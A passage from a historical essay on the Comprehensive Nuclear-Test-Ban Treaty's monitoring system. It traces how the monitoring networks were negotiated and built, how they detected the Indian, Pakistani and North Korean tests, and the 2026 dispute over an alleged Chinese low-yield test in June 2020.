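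The GSE also had influence through its members. Peter Marshall coordinated the design of the monitoring system throughout the negotiations. He was a seismologist at Blacknest, the monitoring branch of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. He had belonged to the GSE since its early days and had been in the British delegation to the three-power talks of 1977 to 1980. The expert group he chaired from late 1994 included many other GSE members.

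Marshall's experts began with a detection target, which the GSE had always avoided setting. They drew up six options, four for networks that could detect an explosion of 1 kt. The other two covered 5 kt and 100 tons, in case the diplomats wanted a cheaper or a more sensitive system. The diplomats chose 1 kt. Some worried that the nuclear powers would treat this figure as permission to test below it. Marshall replied that it served only to decide how many stations to pay for, and the scientists expected the different methods together to detect much smaller explosions. Johnson credits him with explaining the cost and policy consequences of each option so clearly that delegations without experts could choose with some confidence.

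Ringdal and colleagues write that the list of 50 primary seismic stations came largely from the stations in GSETT-3. The overlap between the two networks in August 1996 supports this. The auxiliary network drew much less on GSETT-3, and the negotiators relied on the GSE's advice for it. The group proposed 128 stations, and by the end of 1995 Marshall had agreement on 119 of them.

The 120th station came out of a dispute between China, which wanted another underwater listening station north of Norway, and Russia, which refused. During a break in the meeting, Ringdal and his colleague Mykkeltveit worked out an alternative, a seismic station on the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen. When sound travelling through the ocean hits a steep shore, part of it continues through the ground as a vibration called a T-phase, which a seismometer on the island can record. Both sides accepted the proposal.

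In January 1996, when most delegates thought the networks were settled, Russia asked for new stations at the test sites of all five nuclear powers. It objected that the system would monitor its own site, Novaya Zemlya, more closely than the American one in Nevada. The complaint had some substance, because several sensitive arrays, including Norway's, surround Novaya Zemlya. China protested loudly against closer monitoring of its site at Lop Nor. The five powers then agreed on changes that kept the number of primary stations at 50. A new primary array in Nevada, about 250 km from the test site, replaced a primary station in California, which became auxiliary. In Kazakhstan, a station near the Chinese border became primary and one in the west of the country became auxiliary. As part of the bargain, Russia gave up its plan to use three specially equipped aircraft in place of some of the ground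 stations for detecting radioactivity.

### Seven methods and four networks

A treaty that banned explosions everywhere needed more than seismometers. In 1994 the negotiators compared seven methods:

| Method | What it picks up | Broad international test before 1994 | Place in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | Yes, in 1984 and 1991 | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations |
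| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | No | 80 stations and 16 laboratories |
| Infrasound | Low-frequency sound in the air | No | 60 stations |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | No | 11 stations |
| Satellites | Explosions at high altitude or in space, and activity on the ground | No | None |
| Electromagnetic pulse sensors | The burst of radio energy from an explosion in the air | No | None |
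| Ground-based optical sensors | The flash of an explosion | No | None |

The first four make up the IMS, with 321 stations in all.

It is unclear whether the two decades of joint seismic work decided this choice. Ringdal and colleagues write that the last two methods attracted little interest because countries had shared little knowledge of them and had never jointly tested them on a large scale, which suggests that joint work mattered. But the same was true of radionuclide, infrasound and hydroacoustic monitoring, and the negotiators included all three. Some states did have experience with these methods. Norway and the United States, for example, ran an infrasound station at Karasjok in northern Norway in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but it was an intelligence project that the public heard about only in 1997.

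The three new technologies could detect explosions that seismometers detect poorly. Infrasound and radionuclide stations, for example, can both detect an explosion in the air. The experts had no joint tests of these technologies, so they used calculations instead. To plan the radionuclide network, specialists from two delegations calculated how the weather would spread radioactive debris. They aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1 kt explosion within 14 days, and concluded that this would take 70 to 80 stations and 5 to 10 laboratories.

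Cost and bargaining then changed the plans. The negotiators cut the hydroacoustic network from 16 stations to 11 to save money. Six of the 11 use underwater microphones, and the other five are seismic stations on coasts or islands that record T-phases. All the experts except China's also wanted to monitor noble gases such as xenon, which can seep out of the ground after an underground explosion and are hard to trap. The Chinese experts argued that monitoring them would add greatly to the cost and work only close to the explosion. China eventually accepted a draft that put noble gas equipment at 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations.

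The proposal to include satellites failed mainly because of their cost. China, supported by Pakistan, wanted the treaty organisation to own a network of satellites. Most delegations were unwilling to pay for one and expected to get what they needed from national and commercial satellites. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by the institute that Johnson co-founded, explains that China made the proposal partly to keep national intelligence out of the treaty, because only a few states had much of it. Shared satellites would have given every member the same pictures.

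The dispute over electromagnetic pulse sensors best shows why shared experience mattered. China proposed about 60 ground-based sensors, at relatively low cost. Other experts feared that lightning would set off constant false alarms. China's experts answered that software could distinguish lightning from a bomb, but the others doubted it. Nobody had run a joint trial, which might have settled the question as GSETT-2 had settled whether four data centres were better than one.

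So the negotiators could include a method without joint testing, but testing affected how much they could specify and how far they could trust it. For seismology, they had a working data centre, measurements of what the network missed, and a division into primary and auxiliary stations that came from two global tests. The other three networks copied the seismic network's basic plan of fixed stations reporting to one centre, and engineers would have to find out later how well they performed. In the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), the parties also undertake to examine additional methods, including satellites and electromagnetic pulse monitoring.

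### Who decides that a state has cheated

The negotiators disagreed about how far the international data centre should go in identifying events, a question that had also divided the GSE in 1977. The United States, the only country that had run such a centre, wanted it to list the events, send out the data and leave all interpretation to governments. Many developing countries objected that they could not analyse so much data, and wanted the centre at least to point out which events were clearly natural.

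Ralph Alewine, the American official who coordinated this part of the talks, offered three options in February 1996 and presented the one closest to his government's position as the cheapest. Other delegates pointed out that it was cheapest only for the organisation and would be the most expensive for countries that wanted to take part in decisions, because each would need its own analysts. Germany broke with the United States on this point, and in May the Americans accepted a compromise. Under it, the centre would screen events by standard criteria, filter them further by any criteria a state asked for, and give states some technical help.

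Screening removes events that look natural, for example because they are too deep, and leaves governments a shorter list to examine. It does not identify any event as a nuclear test. Canada had wanted almost the same arrangement in 1977. Few delegations seriously questioned that states should make the final judgement, although some non-aligned members would have liked the centre to say when it had found a violation. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this reliance on states with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose secretariat makes such assessments itself.

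The arrangement protects the centre from having to accuse a member state. It also makes a government without seismologists depend on the judgement of others, even though the treaty gives all parties an equal right of verification.

The negotiators also disagreed over national technical means. The United States said it would sign only if a state could use its own intelligence to support an accusation. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude such intelligence, and both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. The final text allows a state to use this information if it obtained it in keeping with international law, a condition the Russians took to exclude spying.

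### When inspectors may go in

A state that suspects a test can ask for an on-site inspection. The request goes to the Executive Council, which has 51 members elected from six regions. The American delegation wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them. Some of the evidence, including aftershocks and xenon gas, fades quickly, so a long debate would help a state that had cheated. China feared espionage and wanted inspections to require the approval of two thirds of the Council.

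Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations in 1996, proposed requiring a simple majority in favour. The Americans could accept that, but China said it would not sign. In August the two governments agreed on at least 30 votes, halfway between a simple majority of the 51 members (26) and two thirds (34). Under this rule, a state under suspicion can avoid an inspection if 22 members vote no, abstain or stay away.

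The treaty requires inspectors to arrive within a week of the request, because some evidence fades. They have 60 days to inspect, which the Council can extend by up to 70, and they need another vote before they may drill. The inspected state can restrict their access to sensitive places that have nothing to do with the treaty. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay the costs.

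The inspectors may search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres. Ringdal and colleagues point out that the data centre must therefore locate an event closely enough for the true site to lie inside that area with high probability. A circle of that size has a radius of 17.8 km, so if the search area is a circle centred on the estimated location, the estimate can be off by no more than that distance.

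Suppose that the errors of a location in the north–south and east–west directions are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation s. The chance that the true site lies within a distance r of the calculated one is then

P = 1 − exp(−r² / 2s²)

For a 90 per cent chance, r² / 2s² must equal the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30. This gives

s = 17.8 / √(2 × 2.30) ≈ 8.3 km

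So the typical error in each direction can be no more than about 8 km. A P-wave can travel that far in one second, and the stations that record a small explosion may be thousands of kilometres away. Any consistent error in the centre's travel times for a region leaves even less room for random error. For events below magnitude 4, the Arlington centre had usually missed the 1,000-square-kilometre goal. A state that wanted an inspection after a small explosion might therefore need other evidence, such as a satellite image of recent drilling, to decide where to send the team.

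### A ban on explosions of any size

At the start of the talks, each nuclear power wanted some exception to the ban. Britain and France wanted the right to test the safety of their weapons. The US Defense Department favoured allowing explosions of up to 500 tons. China wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The negotiators also had to decide whether to allow hydronuclear experiments, which release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy, in some proposals no more than that of four pounds (1.8 kg) of chemical explosive. The five powers tried for more than a year to agree on a limit among themselves but failed, because they differed in how much they could learn from small explosions.

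Both sides of this debate appealed to verification. In 1994 supporters of exceptions argued that it made little sense to ban experiments too small for anyone to detect. From early 1995 their opponents argued that exceptions would make a ban harder to verify, because preparations for a permitted experiment at a test site would look much like those for a forbidden test. An accuser would also have to prove how large an explosion had been, which the quarrel over the 150-kiloton limit had shown could be hard. Under a complete ban, evidence of any nuclear explosion would be enough.

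In June 1995 France announced that it would resume testing. Protesters in several countries boycotted French wine and demonstrated outside French embassies. On 4 August JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, published its conclusion that explosions below one kiloton would add little to the safety of American weapons. France endorsed a complete ban on 10 August and Clinton did the same the next day. Johnson believes that public anger decided the matter and that the scientists' report mainly helped to justify it. The protests and the report came within weeks of each other, so we cannot tell from the dates which counted for more, and Clinton had reason to want both public support and a scientific justification.

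Britain followed in September and Russia formally in May 1996. China gave up its civil explosions that June in return for a clause that lets a future conference reconsider them if every party agrees. Article I of the treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

The ban has no lower limit, but the negotiators had designed the monitoring system around explosions of 1 kt. They were counting on uncertainty to deter smaller tests, because a state could not be sure how small an explosion would escape notice. They could reasonably expect this to deter a government that feared exposure, but it would not help them detect a test that took place anyway.

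### Forty-four ratifications

The hardest dispute was over when the treaty would take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect. By 1996 it was nearing that number without the two countries that had the most chemical weapons, which made many delegates wary of using a simple number again. Britain, China and Russia insisted that the test ban must also bind India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that could build nuclear weapons. Most other delegations preferred a more flexible rule.

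No one wanted to name the three states as targets, so Britain suggested basing the rule for entry into force on the monitoring system. Under Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996, the treaty would enter into force once every state with a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory had ratified it. The scientists had warned that such a rule would make their choice of sites a political dispute, and it soon did. On 26 June India demanded that the negotiators delete every mention of monitoring facilities on its territory.

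The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* defines the IMS as the facilities listed in its first annex, so India's four stations were no longer part of it. The annex still has four entries where the country and place are "to be determined", and their position in the alphabetical list of states shows that the missing country is India. Johnson reports that the British scientists who had designed the network were among those who most regretted their government's formula.

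India had been part of the technical work since the GSE's first session, and an Indian diplomat, Ajit Kumar, oversaw the seismic negotiations in 1994. This cooperation did not commit the Indian government to the outcome. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, argued that the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, and that India could not accept limits on its own capability under those conditions. India also wanted to keep the option of testing. According to later reports, a new prime minister authorised nuclear tests in May 1996, but he lost office after 12 days, before the tests could take place.

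Ramaker then dropped the station list. His new rule required ratification by all 44 participating members of the newly enlarged CD that appeared in the IAEA's lists of countries with nuclear reactors. India, Israel and Pakistan were still among them. Any one of the 44 can block the treaty's entry into force indefinitely by not ratifying. If the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could hold a conference to encourage the others, but could not waive the requirement.

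Johnson doubts that Britain, China or Russia would have rejected the treaty over a looser clause. Her evidence for Russia is thin, and she treats it with caution: a former American official remembered a memo from Moscow proposing that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty alone if the CD could not finish it. But the British position did turn out to be negotiable. Clinton raised the matter with Prime Minister John Major at a summit at the end of June, and the British government told its ambassador to be more flexible, though by then Ramaker had declared the negotiations over.

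The entry-into-force clause probably explains India's veto better than it explains India's refusal to sign. On 8 August Ghose proposed that 65 ratifications should be enough to bring the treaty into force, and warned that India would block the text if the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification. Under her proposal the other states could have gone ahead without India, so a government that only wanted to stay out would have had no reason to stop them.

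### Around the veto

The CD decides by consensus, so India alone could block the treaty there. In August it refused to let the negotiating committee adopt Ramaker's final text or even attach the text to the committee's report. India and Iran then prevented the CD from sending that report, which did not include the treaty, to the UN General Assembly.

On 22 August, just before the meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador gave a speech thanking his colleagues and asked for the treaty text to be issued as an official document of the CD. Governments often made such requests for agreements they had negotiated elsewhere. The president of the CD recorded the decision before anyone objected. The text now had a document number, though the CD had not adopted it.

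A few hours later, Australia asked for a meeting of the General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. It submitted the same text with a resolution that 127 states co-sponsored, more than two thirds of the UN's members, so India had no prospect of amending the text. Some non-aligned governments that supported the treaty complained that the manoeuvre undermined the CD's consensus rule. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan, India and Libya voted against. Pakistan voted in favour but said it would not sign until the situation in its region allowed, which other delegations understood to mean until India signed. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and 71 states signed that day, including all five recognised nuclear powers.

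## Building and using the system without a treaty in force, 1996 to 2026

The GSE finished its work in August 1996, a month before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty creates a permanent organisation in Vienna only when it enters into force, but it requires the monitoring system to be ready by then. The states that had signed therefore set up a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996 to build the system. Its staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat, started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997. Most people call the Commission and its secretariat together the CTBTO. Both are still provisional after thirty years because the treaty has not entered into force.

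### Old members, new institution

In 1997 the Commission created Working Group A for administrative matters and Working Group B for verification. Dahlman, who had chaired the GSE since the early 1980s, led Working Group B until 2006. Ringdal was one of its task leaders until 2016, and Mykkeltveit held similar posts until 2019.

They took unfinished work on calibration with them. The GSE's last evaluation had asked the future data centre to put calibration first. In 1999 Ringdal organised an international effort to calibrate the seismic stations, with a seminar in Oslo every year for five years and specialists from about twenty countries. Ringdal and colleagues consider the results essential to the network's calibration, though they are again judging their own work.

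Working Group B still settles the kind of question the GSE used to settle. In 2025 it approved a new program, NET-VISA, to produce the list of events that analysts start from. The older method looks for a place and time consistent with enough signals. NET-VISA uses statistics on past events and on each station's behaviour to calculate which set of events best explains the signals, as well as the lack of signals at stations that should have recorded something.

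The Commission introduced a common budget, its own staff and the certification of stations. GSETT-3 had run on whatever each government chose to pay for, whereas the Commission charges every signatory a share of the budget. It had 325 staff at the end of 2025, about two thirds of them in verification. The GSE had accepted the stations that countries could offer, good or bad, but an IMS station must meet every technical specification and performance criterion before the Commission certifies it. The Commission reviews the certificate whenever a major repair or new equipment changes how the station records.

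Any state that has signed the treaty belongs to the Commission, whether or not it has ratified. The United States and China have therefore had seats, votes and access to the data from the beginning. Pakistan has not signed, but it has attended formal meetings as an observer.

### From one certified station to 307 facilities

The large Norwegian array that the Pentagon had tried to cut to three clusters in 1976 became the first facility to receive a certificate, in 2000. By 2017 nearly 90 per cent of the 337 planned facilities were in place, and 303 had certificates by November 2021. The number certified has risen by only four since then. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations and 14 certified laboratories at the end of 2025, or 307 facilities, and the total was still 307 in July 2026.

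| Network | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction or negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 321 | 293 | 8 | 7 | 13 |

Before 1996 only the seismic method had been through a broad international trial, yet the other three networks are now at least as close to completion. The hydroacoustic network is complete, and each of the rest is between 90 and 92 per cent certified. Twenty years of joint testing gave the seismologists a better design to start from, but engineers could evidently build the other networks without such testing once they had money and a legal mandate. Noble-gas equipment, which China resisted during the negotiations, is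 further behind, with 32 of 40 planned systems in place and 26 certified.

Most of the missing stations probably depend more on politics than on engineering. The 13 stations not yet started presumably include the four for which the treaty names no host country, a gap left when India withdrew its own stations. China signed the treaty in 1996, but its first station to be certified, a radionuclide station, was not certified until December 2016. Four more Chinese stations followed in 2017 and an infrasound station in 2025.

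Meanwhile, the older stations are wearing out. In 2025 the Commission worked on 62 projects to replace or largely renovate equipment at certified facilities, and finished 13 of them. It was also preparing to send a ship to repair the undersea cable of a hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. The treaty makes host countries pay to run auxiliary seismic stations. Several developing countries cannot afford to, so the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help keep those stations running. Relying on host countries for funding was already a weakness of GSETT-3, and the negotiators carried it over into the treaty.

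### A flat budget and unpaid dues

The 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million. The Commission counts a euro as a dollar for this purpose, so the total is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025, which amounts to a cut once prices rise. To soften the cut, member states gave up $12.4 million in refunds from an earlier surplus, most of it for maintaining stations.

Some states also pay their dues late or not at all. By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, down from about 94 or 95 per cent a year earlier. If dues were meant to cover the whole budget, about $22 million was unpaid. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 104 states as having paid in full by 31 December 2025, including Russia but not the United States.

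The United States has fallen behind before, and in May 2007 it lost its vote in the Commission because it owed $38 million in dues dating back to 2002. Its share was then nearly a quarter of a $100 million budget, according to The Washington Times (2007). If the share is still about that size, the United States must have paid part of its 2025 dues, because the total missing from all countries was smaller than the US share.

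The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists only 95 states as having paid that year's dues in full by 23 August 2026. The United States and Russia are not among them, and China had paid part of its dues. The same week, the European Union told Working Group B that it was worried about the frozen budget and asked states in arrears to pay without further delay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

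### India and Pakistan, 1998

The first nuclear tests after the treaty opened for signature came while GSETT-3 was still running and before any station was certified. On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had fired three devices. They exploded almost simultaneously, so seismologists saw a single event, which the US Geological Survey measured at magnitude 5.2. Pakistan tested on 28 May (magnitude 4.8) and again on 30 May (4.6).

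The magnitudes did not fit the yields that the two governments announced. India put its total for 11 May at more than 50 kt. For magnitude 5.2, the formula for eastern Kazakhstan gives 10 kt, and the one for Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the seismic signal, gives 38 kt. Most foreign seismologists settled on 10 to 20 kt. For Pakistan they estimated roughly 10 kt on 28 May and 5 kt on 30 May, also far below the official figures. They had no calibration shot at either site, so these estimates are uncertain, but India's figure would require rock even more absorbent than Nevada's.

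On 13 May India announced two more explosions, both below one kiloton. No seismic station is known to have recorded them, not even one in Pakistan about 700 km away. They may have been smaller than India said, or loose dry sand may have absorbed most of the energy. Ringdal and colleagues write that the network detected all the Indian and Pakistani tests, but this is true only of those on 11, 28 and 30 May. The 13 May explosions were an early sign that tests below a kiloton might go unnoticed, because without India's announcement nobody outside the country would have had a reason to look for them.

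### North Korea, 2006 to 2017

North Korea has carried out all six declared nuclear tests of this century, each at the same site. The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna detected them all. The yields below are commonly published estimates, and the true figures are unknown outside North Korea.

| Date | Magnitude (IDC) | Magnitude (US Geological Survey) | Estimated yield | Radioactive xenon |
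|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 4.3 | below 1 kt | Found in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2 to 5 kt | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6 to 16 kt | Found in Japan and Russia about eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 5.1 | about 10 kt | Nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 10 to 25 kt | Nothing conclusive |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 140 to 250 kt | Nothing conclusive |

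The centre's magnitudes are lower than the American ones every time, usually by 0.2, as the GSE's evaluators had noticed in 1996. The gap affects yield estimates. For the February 2013 test, the Kazakh formula gives 4 kt with the centre's magnitude and 7 kt with the American one.

After North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009, governments received an automatic estimate of the time, place and size within about two hours. In 2013 the estimate took little more than one hour and arrived before North Korea announced the test. Analysts had a reviewed result about two days after each test. About 20 stations recorded the explosion in 2006, 61 in 2009, 96 in 2013 and more than 100 in 2017. The number rose both because the network was growing and because the explosions were getting larger, which allowed more stations to detect them. The 2006 test is better evidence of the network's sensitivity, because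 the network detected an explosion of probably about 0.7 kt, below its target of 1 kt, while many stations were still missing.

Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. Radioactive xenon can. This mattered for the smallest test, because a state could in principle stack several hundred tons of chemical explosive in a tunnel. At the time of the 2006 test, only about a quarter of the planned noble gas stations existed, but one of them, at Yellowknife in northern Canada, detected some of the gas. Specialists calculated how the winds had blown over the previous two weeks and found that the xenon could have come from North Korea.

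In 2009 the explosion was several times larger and the network had more stations, but none found any xenon, perhaps because the rock sealed the gas in. Few doubted that the test was nuclear, but this was an inference from how hard it would have been to assemble thousands of tons of TNT unnoticed.

The detection in 2013 came almost too late, because half of any xenon-133 decays in a little over five days and less than a thousandth remains after eight weeks. The Japanese station found it together with xenon-131m, which decays more slowly. The proportion of xenon-131m rises with time, so specialists could use it to work out that both isotopes had formed around the time of the explosion. North Korea may have released the gas by opening a tunnel.

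Xenon is also hard to interpret because reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release it all the time. So for four of North Korea's six tests, governments relied on seismology, the country's announcements and whatever their intelligence services knew. Since 2008 the European Union has paid for a project to measure the background xenon. Three transportable detectors now measure it in Japan, the latest at Fukuoka since January 2025.

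### Stations that stop sending

The host country operates the stations on its territory and can interrupt them. On 8 August 2019 an accidental explosion, apparently involving a nuclear power source, killed several people and released radioactive material at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. Three seismic stations and an infrasound station recorded it. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and two in Siberia stopped on 13 August. Russian operators reported technical faults, and all four later resumed.

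Four faults within a few days at stations that could have sampled the cloud are unlikely to be a coincidence. But nobody outside Russia could prove that officials had ordered the stations to stop sending data, and the Commission could not compel a signatory to restore it. Chinese stations also had frequent interruptions that year. The United States hosts 39 certified facilities and Russia 32, more than any other countries, so the network depends most on two of the states it has to monitor.

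### A withdrawn ratification and talk of new tests

Tonga signed and ratified the treaty in the summer of 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia, the ninth, ratified the treaty but later withdrew its ratification.

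The US Senate voted down the treaty in October 1999. Russia ratified it the following year. In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking the ratification. Russian officials said this matched the American position and that Russia would not test unless the United States did.

The withdrawal has made little difference to Russia's technical work so far. Russia is still a signatory, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* holds that all signatories are legally bound to respect the treaty's central purpose. In 2025 Russia paid its dues in full, and the Commission trained operators of Russian stations at Dubna. Because membership in the Commission requires only a signature, Russia could take back a political commitment without leaving the monitoring system, and the United States and China have been able to use the system for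 thirty years without accepting the whole treaty.

American policy became less clear on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and does so all the time by means other than explosions. Some people thought the president meant explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. The energy secretary then spoke of "noncritical" explosions, which involve no nuclear chain reaction. Within a week of Trump's announcement, Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

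"Equal basis" could also refer to very small explosions. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The United States understands this to forbid any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of conducting low-yield tests on Novaya Zemlya. Russia denied the charge, and the CTBTO said its stations had detected nothing unusual. An experiment of this kind may release less energy than a ton of TNT, so the stations would be expected to detect nothing unusual even if the accusation was true.

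On the day of Trump's announcement, Robert Floyd, who heads the secretariat in Vienna, said his network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO (2025)). That claim stood for less than four months. In April 2026 he told an audience at the United Nations that if one country tested, others would follow. By the middle of November neither the United States nor Russia had announced an explosive test.

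### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno alleged at the CD in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He said China had conducted one test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. China, whose last acknowledged test was in 1996, called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

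Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time, and he placed it about 450 miles (720 km) away at Lop Nor. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". The negotiators had made this station, PS23 near the Chinese border, a primary station in January 1996, when China was protesting against closer monitoring of Lop Nor.

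Floyd published his stations' findings the same day. They had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 on 22 June 2020 (CTBTO, 2026). Floyd explained that the network can currently identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These two were far below that level, so he could not confidently say what had caused them from the recordings alone.

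The 500-tonne threshold is half the 1 kt that the negotiators planned for. It applies to identifying an explosion, and a sensitive station will often record much weaker events, as PS23 did. By the formulas used earlier, 500 tonnes corresponds to magnitude 3.7 in Nevada and 4.2 in eastern Kazakhstan. An event of magnitude 2.75 shakes the ground at most one-eighth as much as either. Surface waves from such a small event are usually too weak to measure at a distant station, which rules out the best test for telling an explosion from an earthquake. A single station also cannot determine how deep the source was.

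How large would the explosion have been, if it was one? The Kazakh formula gives

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

which is about 5 tonnes. The Nevada formula gives about 36 tonnes. Seismologists derived both from much larger explosions, so these are rough figures. They assume that the rock was in close contact with the device. In 1959 the Berkner panel thought that a large cavity would reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, and with that factor the range becomes 50 to 360 tonnes. The American allegation of a muffled test in the hundreds of tons is therefore compatible with the signal. So is a much smaller explosion, and so is an ordinary small earthquake.

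The double signal does not help much either. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes that two jolts close together can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. After North Korea's 2017 test, the network recorded a smaller event about eight minutes later, which seismologists interpreted as a collapse. But a collapse happens where the explosion was, and the coordinates that Floyd published for the two events of 2020 are about 59 km apart. Both are also roughly 100 km from the area where China held its last underground tests. These distances are only weak evidence against the American account, because the estimated location of a tiny event can easily be wrong by tens of kilometres when there are very few recordings, and a state may dig a new tunnel elsewhere. Yeaw's "singular explosion", however, leaves the second event unexplained.

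Ben Dando, a seismologist at NORSAR, told NPR (2026) that he saw no strong conclusive evidence and that nobody could confirm or deny a test at this point. That is the fairest reading of the public data. Others claimed more than the data allow. One news report's headline, *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*, will have led many readers to think that there was no test. In September, *30 years later* (2026), from the anti-nuclear physicians' organisation IPPNW, went further and stated that all signatories comply with the treaty, which the stations cannot establish for explosions below their threshold.

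Still, the system narrowed the dispute. It confirmed that something happened at the time the Americans named, located it approximately, and gave every signatory access to the readings, so no government had to rely on Washington for evidence of the signal. The readings also make it very unlikely that China set off an explosion of 500 tonnes or more in close contact with the rock at that time. The remaining claim is of a smaller or muffled explosion, for which the American government would have to rely on intelligence it has not fully published. The treaty leaves each government to judge for itself, but most governments cannot see that intelligence.

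If the treaty were in force, a government could demand that China provide an explanation within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. Inspectors could listen for aftershocks, sample soil gases and drill for radioactive debris. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists inspections among the tools that are unavailable until the treaty enters into force, and Floyd made the same point in his February statement.

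But an inspection might not have settled this case. The United States would have needed 30 votes in the Executive Council, and it made its allegation public more than five and a half years after the event, when the aftershocks and the xenon were long gone. A circular search area of the permitted size would also have been less than 36 km across, too small to contain both of the published locations. The team would have needed satellite pictures or other intelligence to know where to dig. Inspections are most useful when a government asks for them within days and already has a fairly exact place in mind.

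### Three responses in late 2026

The US government has since worked on its own ability to detect muffled tests. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA (2026)). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment directly with the allegation against China. American analysts may learn from the experiment what a decoupled explosion looks like at high frequencies, but it cannot recover evidence from 2020.

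Washington has also tried direct talks. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. The nearest precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which worked partly because the American and Soviet governments were both testing openly and could offer an explosion to measure. China, by contrast, denies having tested since 1996.

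The CTBTO is rehearsing inspections that it has no right to carry out while the treaty is not in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were in Namibia for its first full field exercise since 2014. Floyd described the exercise in an interview with the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The organisers had invented a suspected test and planted clues in the landscape, without using any nuclear material. One team searched for the clues, another played the government that had asked for the inspection, and a third played officials of the inspected state.

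## Why the group succeeded, and attempts to repeat it, 1996 to 2026

The GSE succeeded in the sense that the stations that recorded the two small tremors of June 2020 follow a plan it first drew up in 1978. But it had little to do with the 1993 decision to negotiate a ban, and it could do nothing about the ratifications that are still missing. The success that needs explaining is therefore fairly narrow. Government experts from hostile blocs agreed on one monitoring system and kept improving it for more than seventeen years before the CD opened negotiations.

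### What the participants credit

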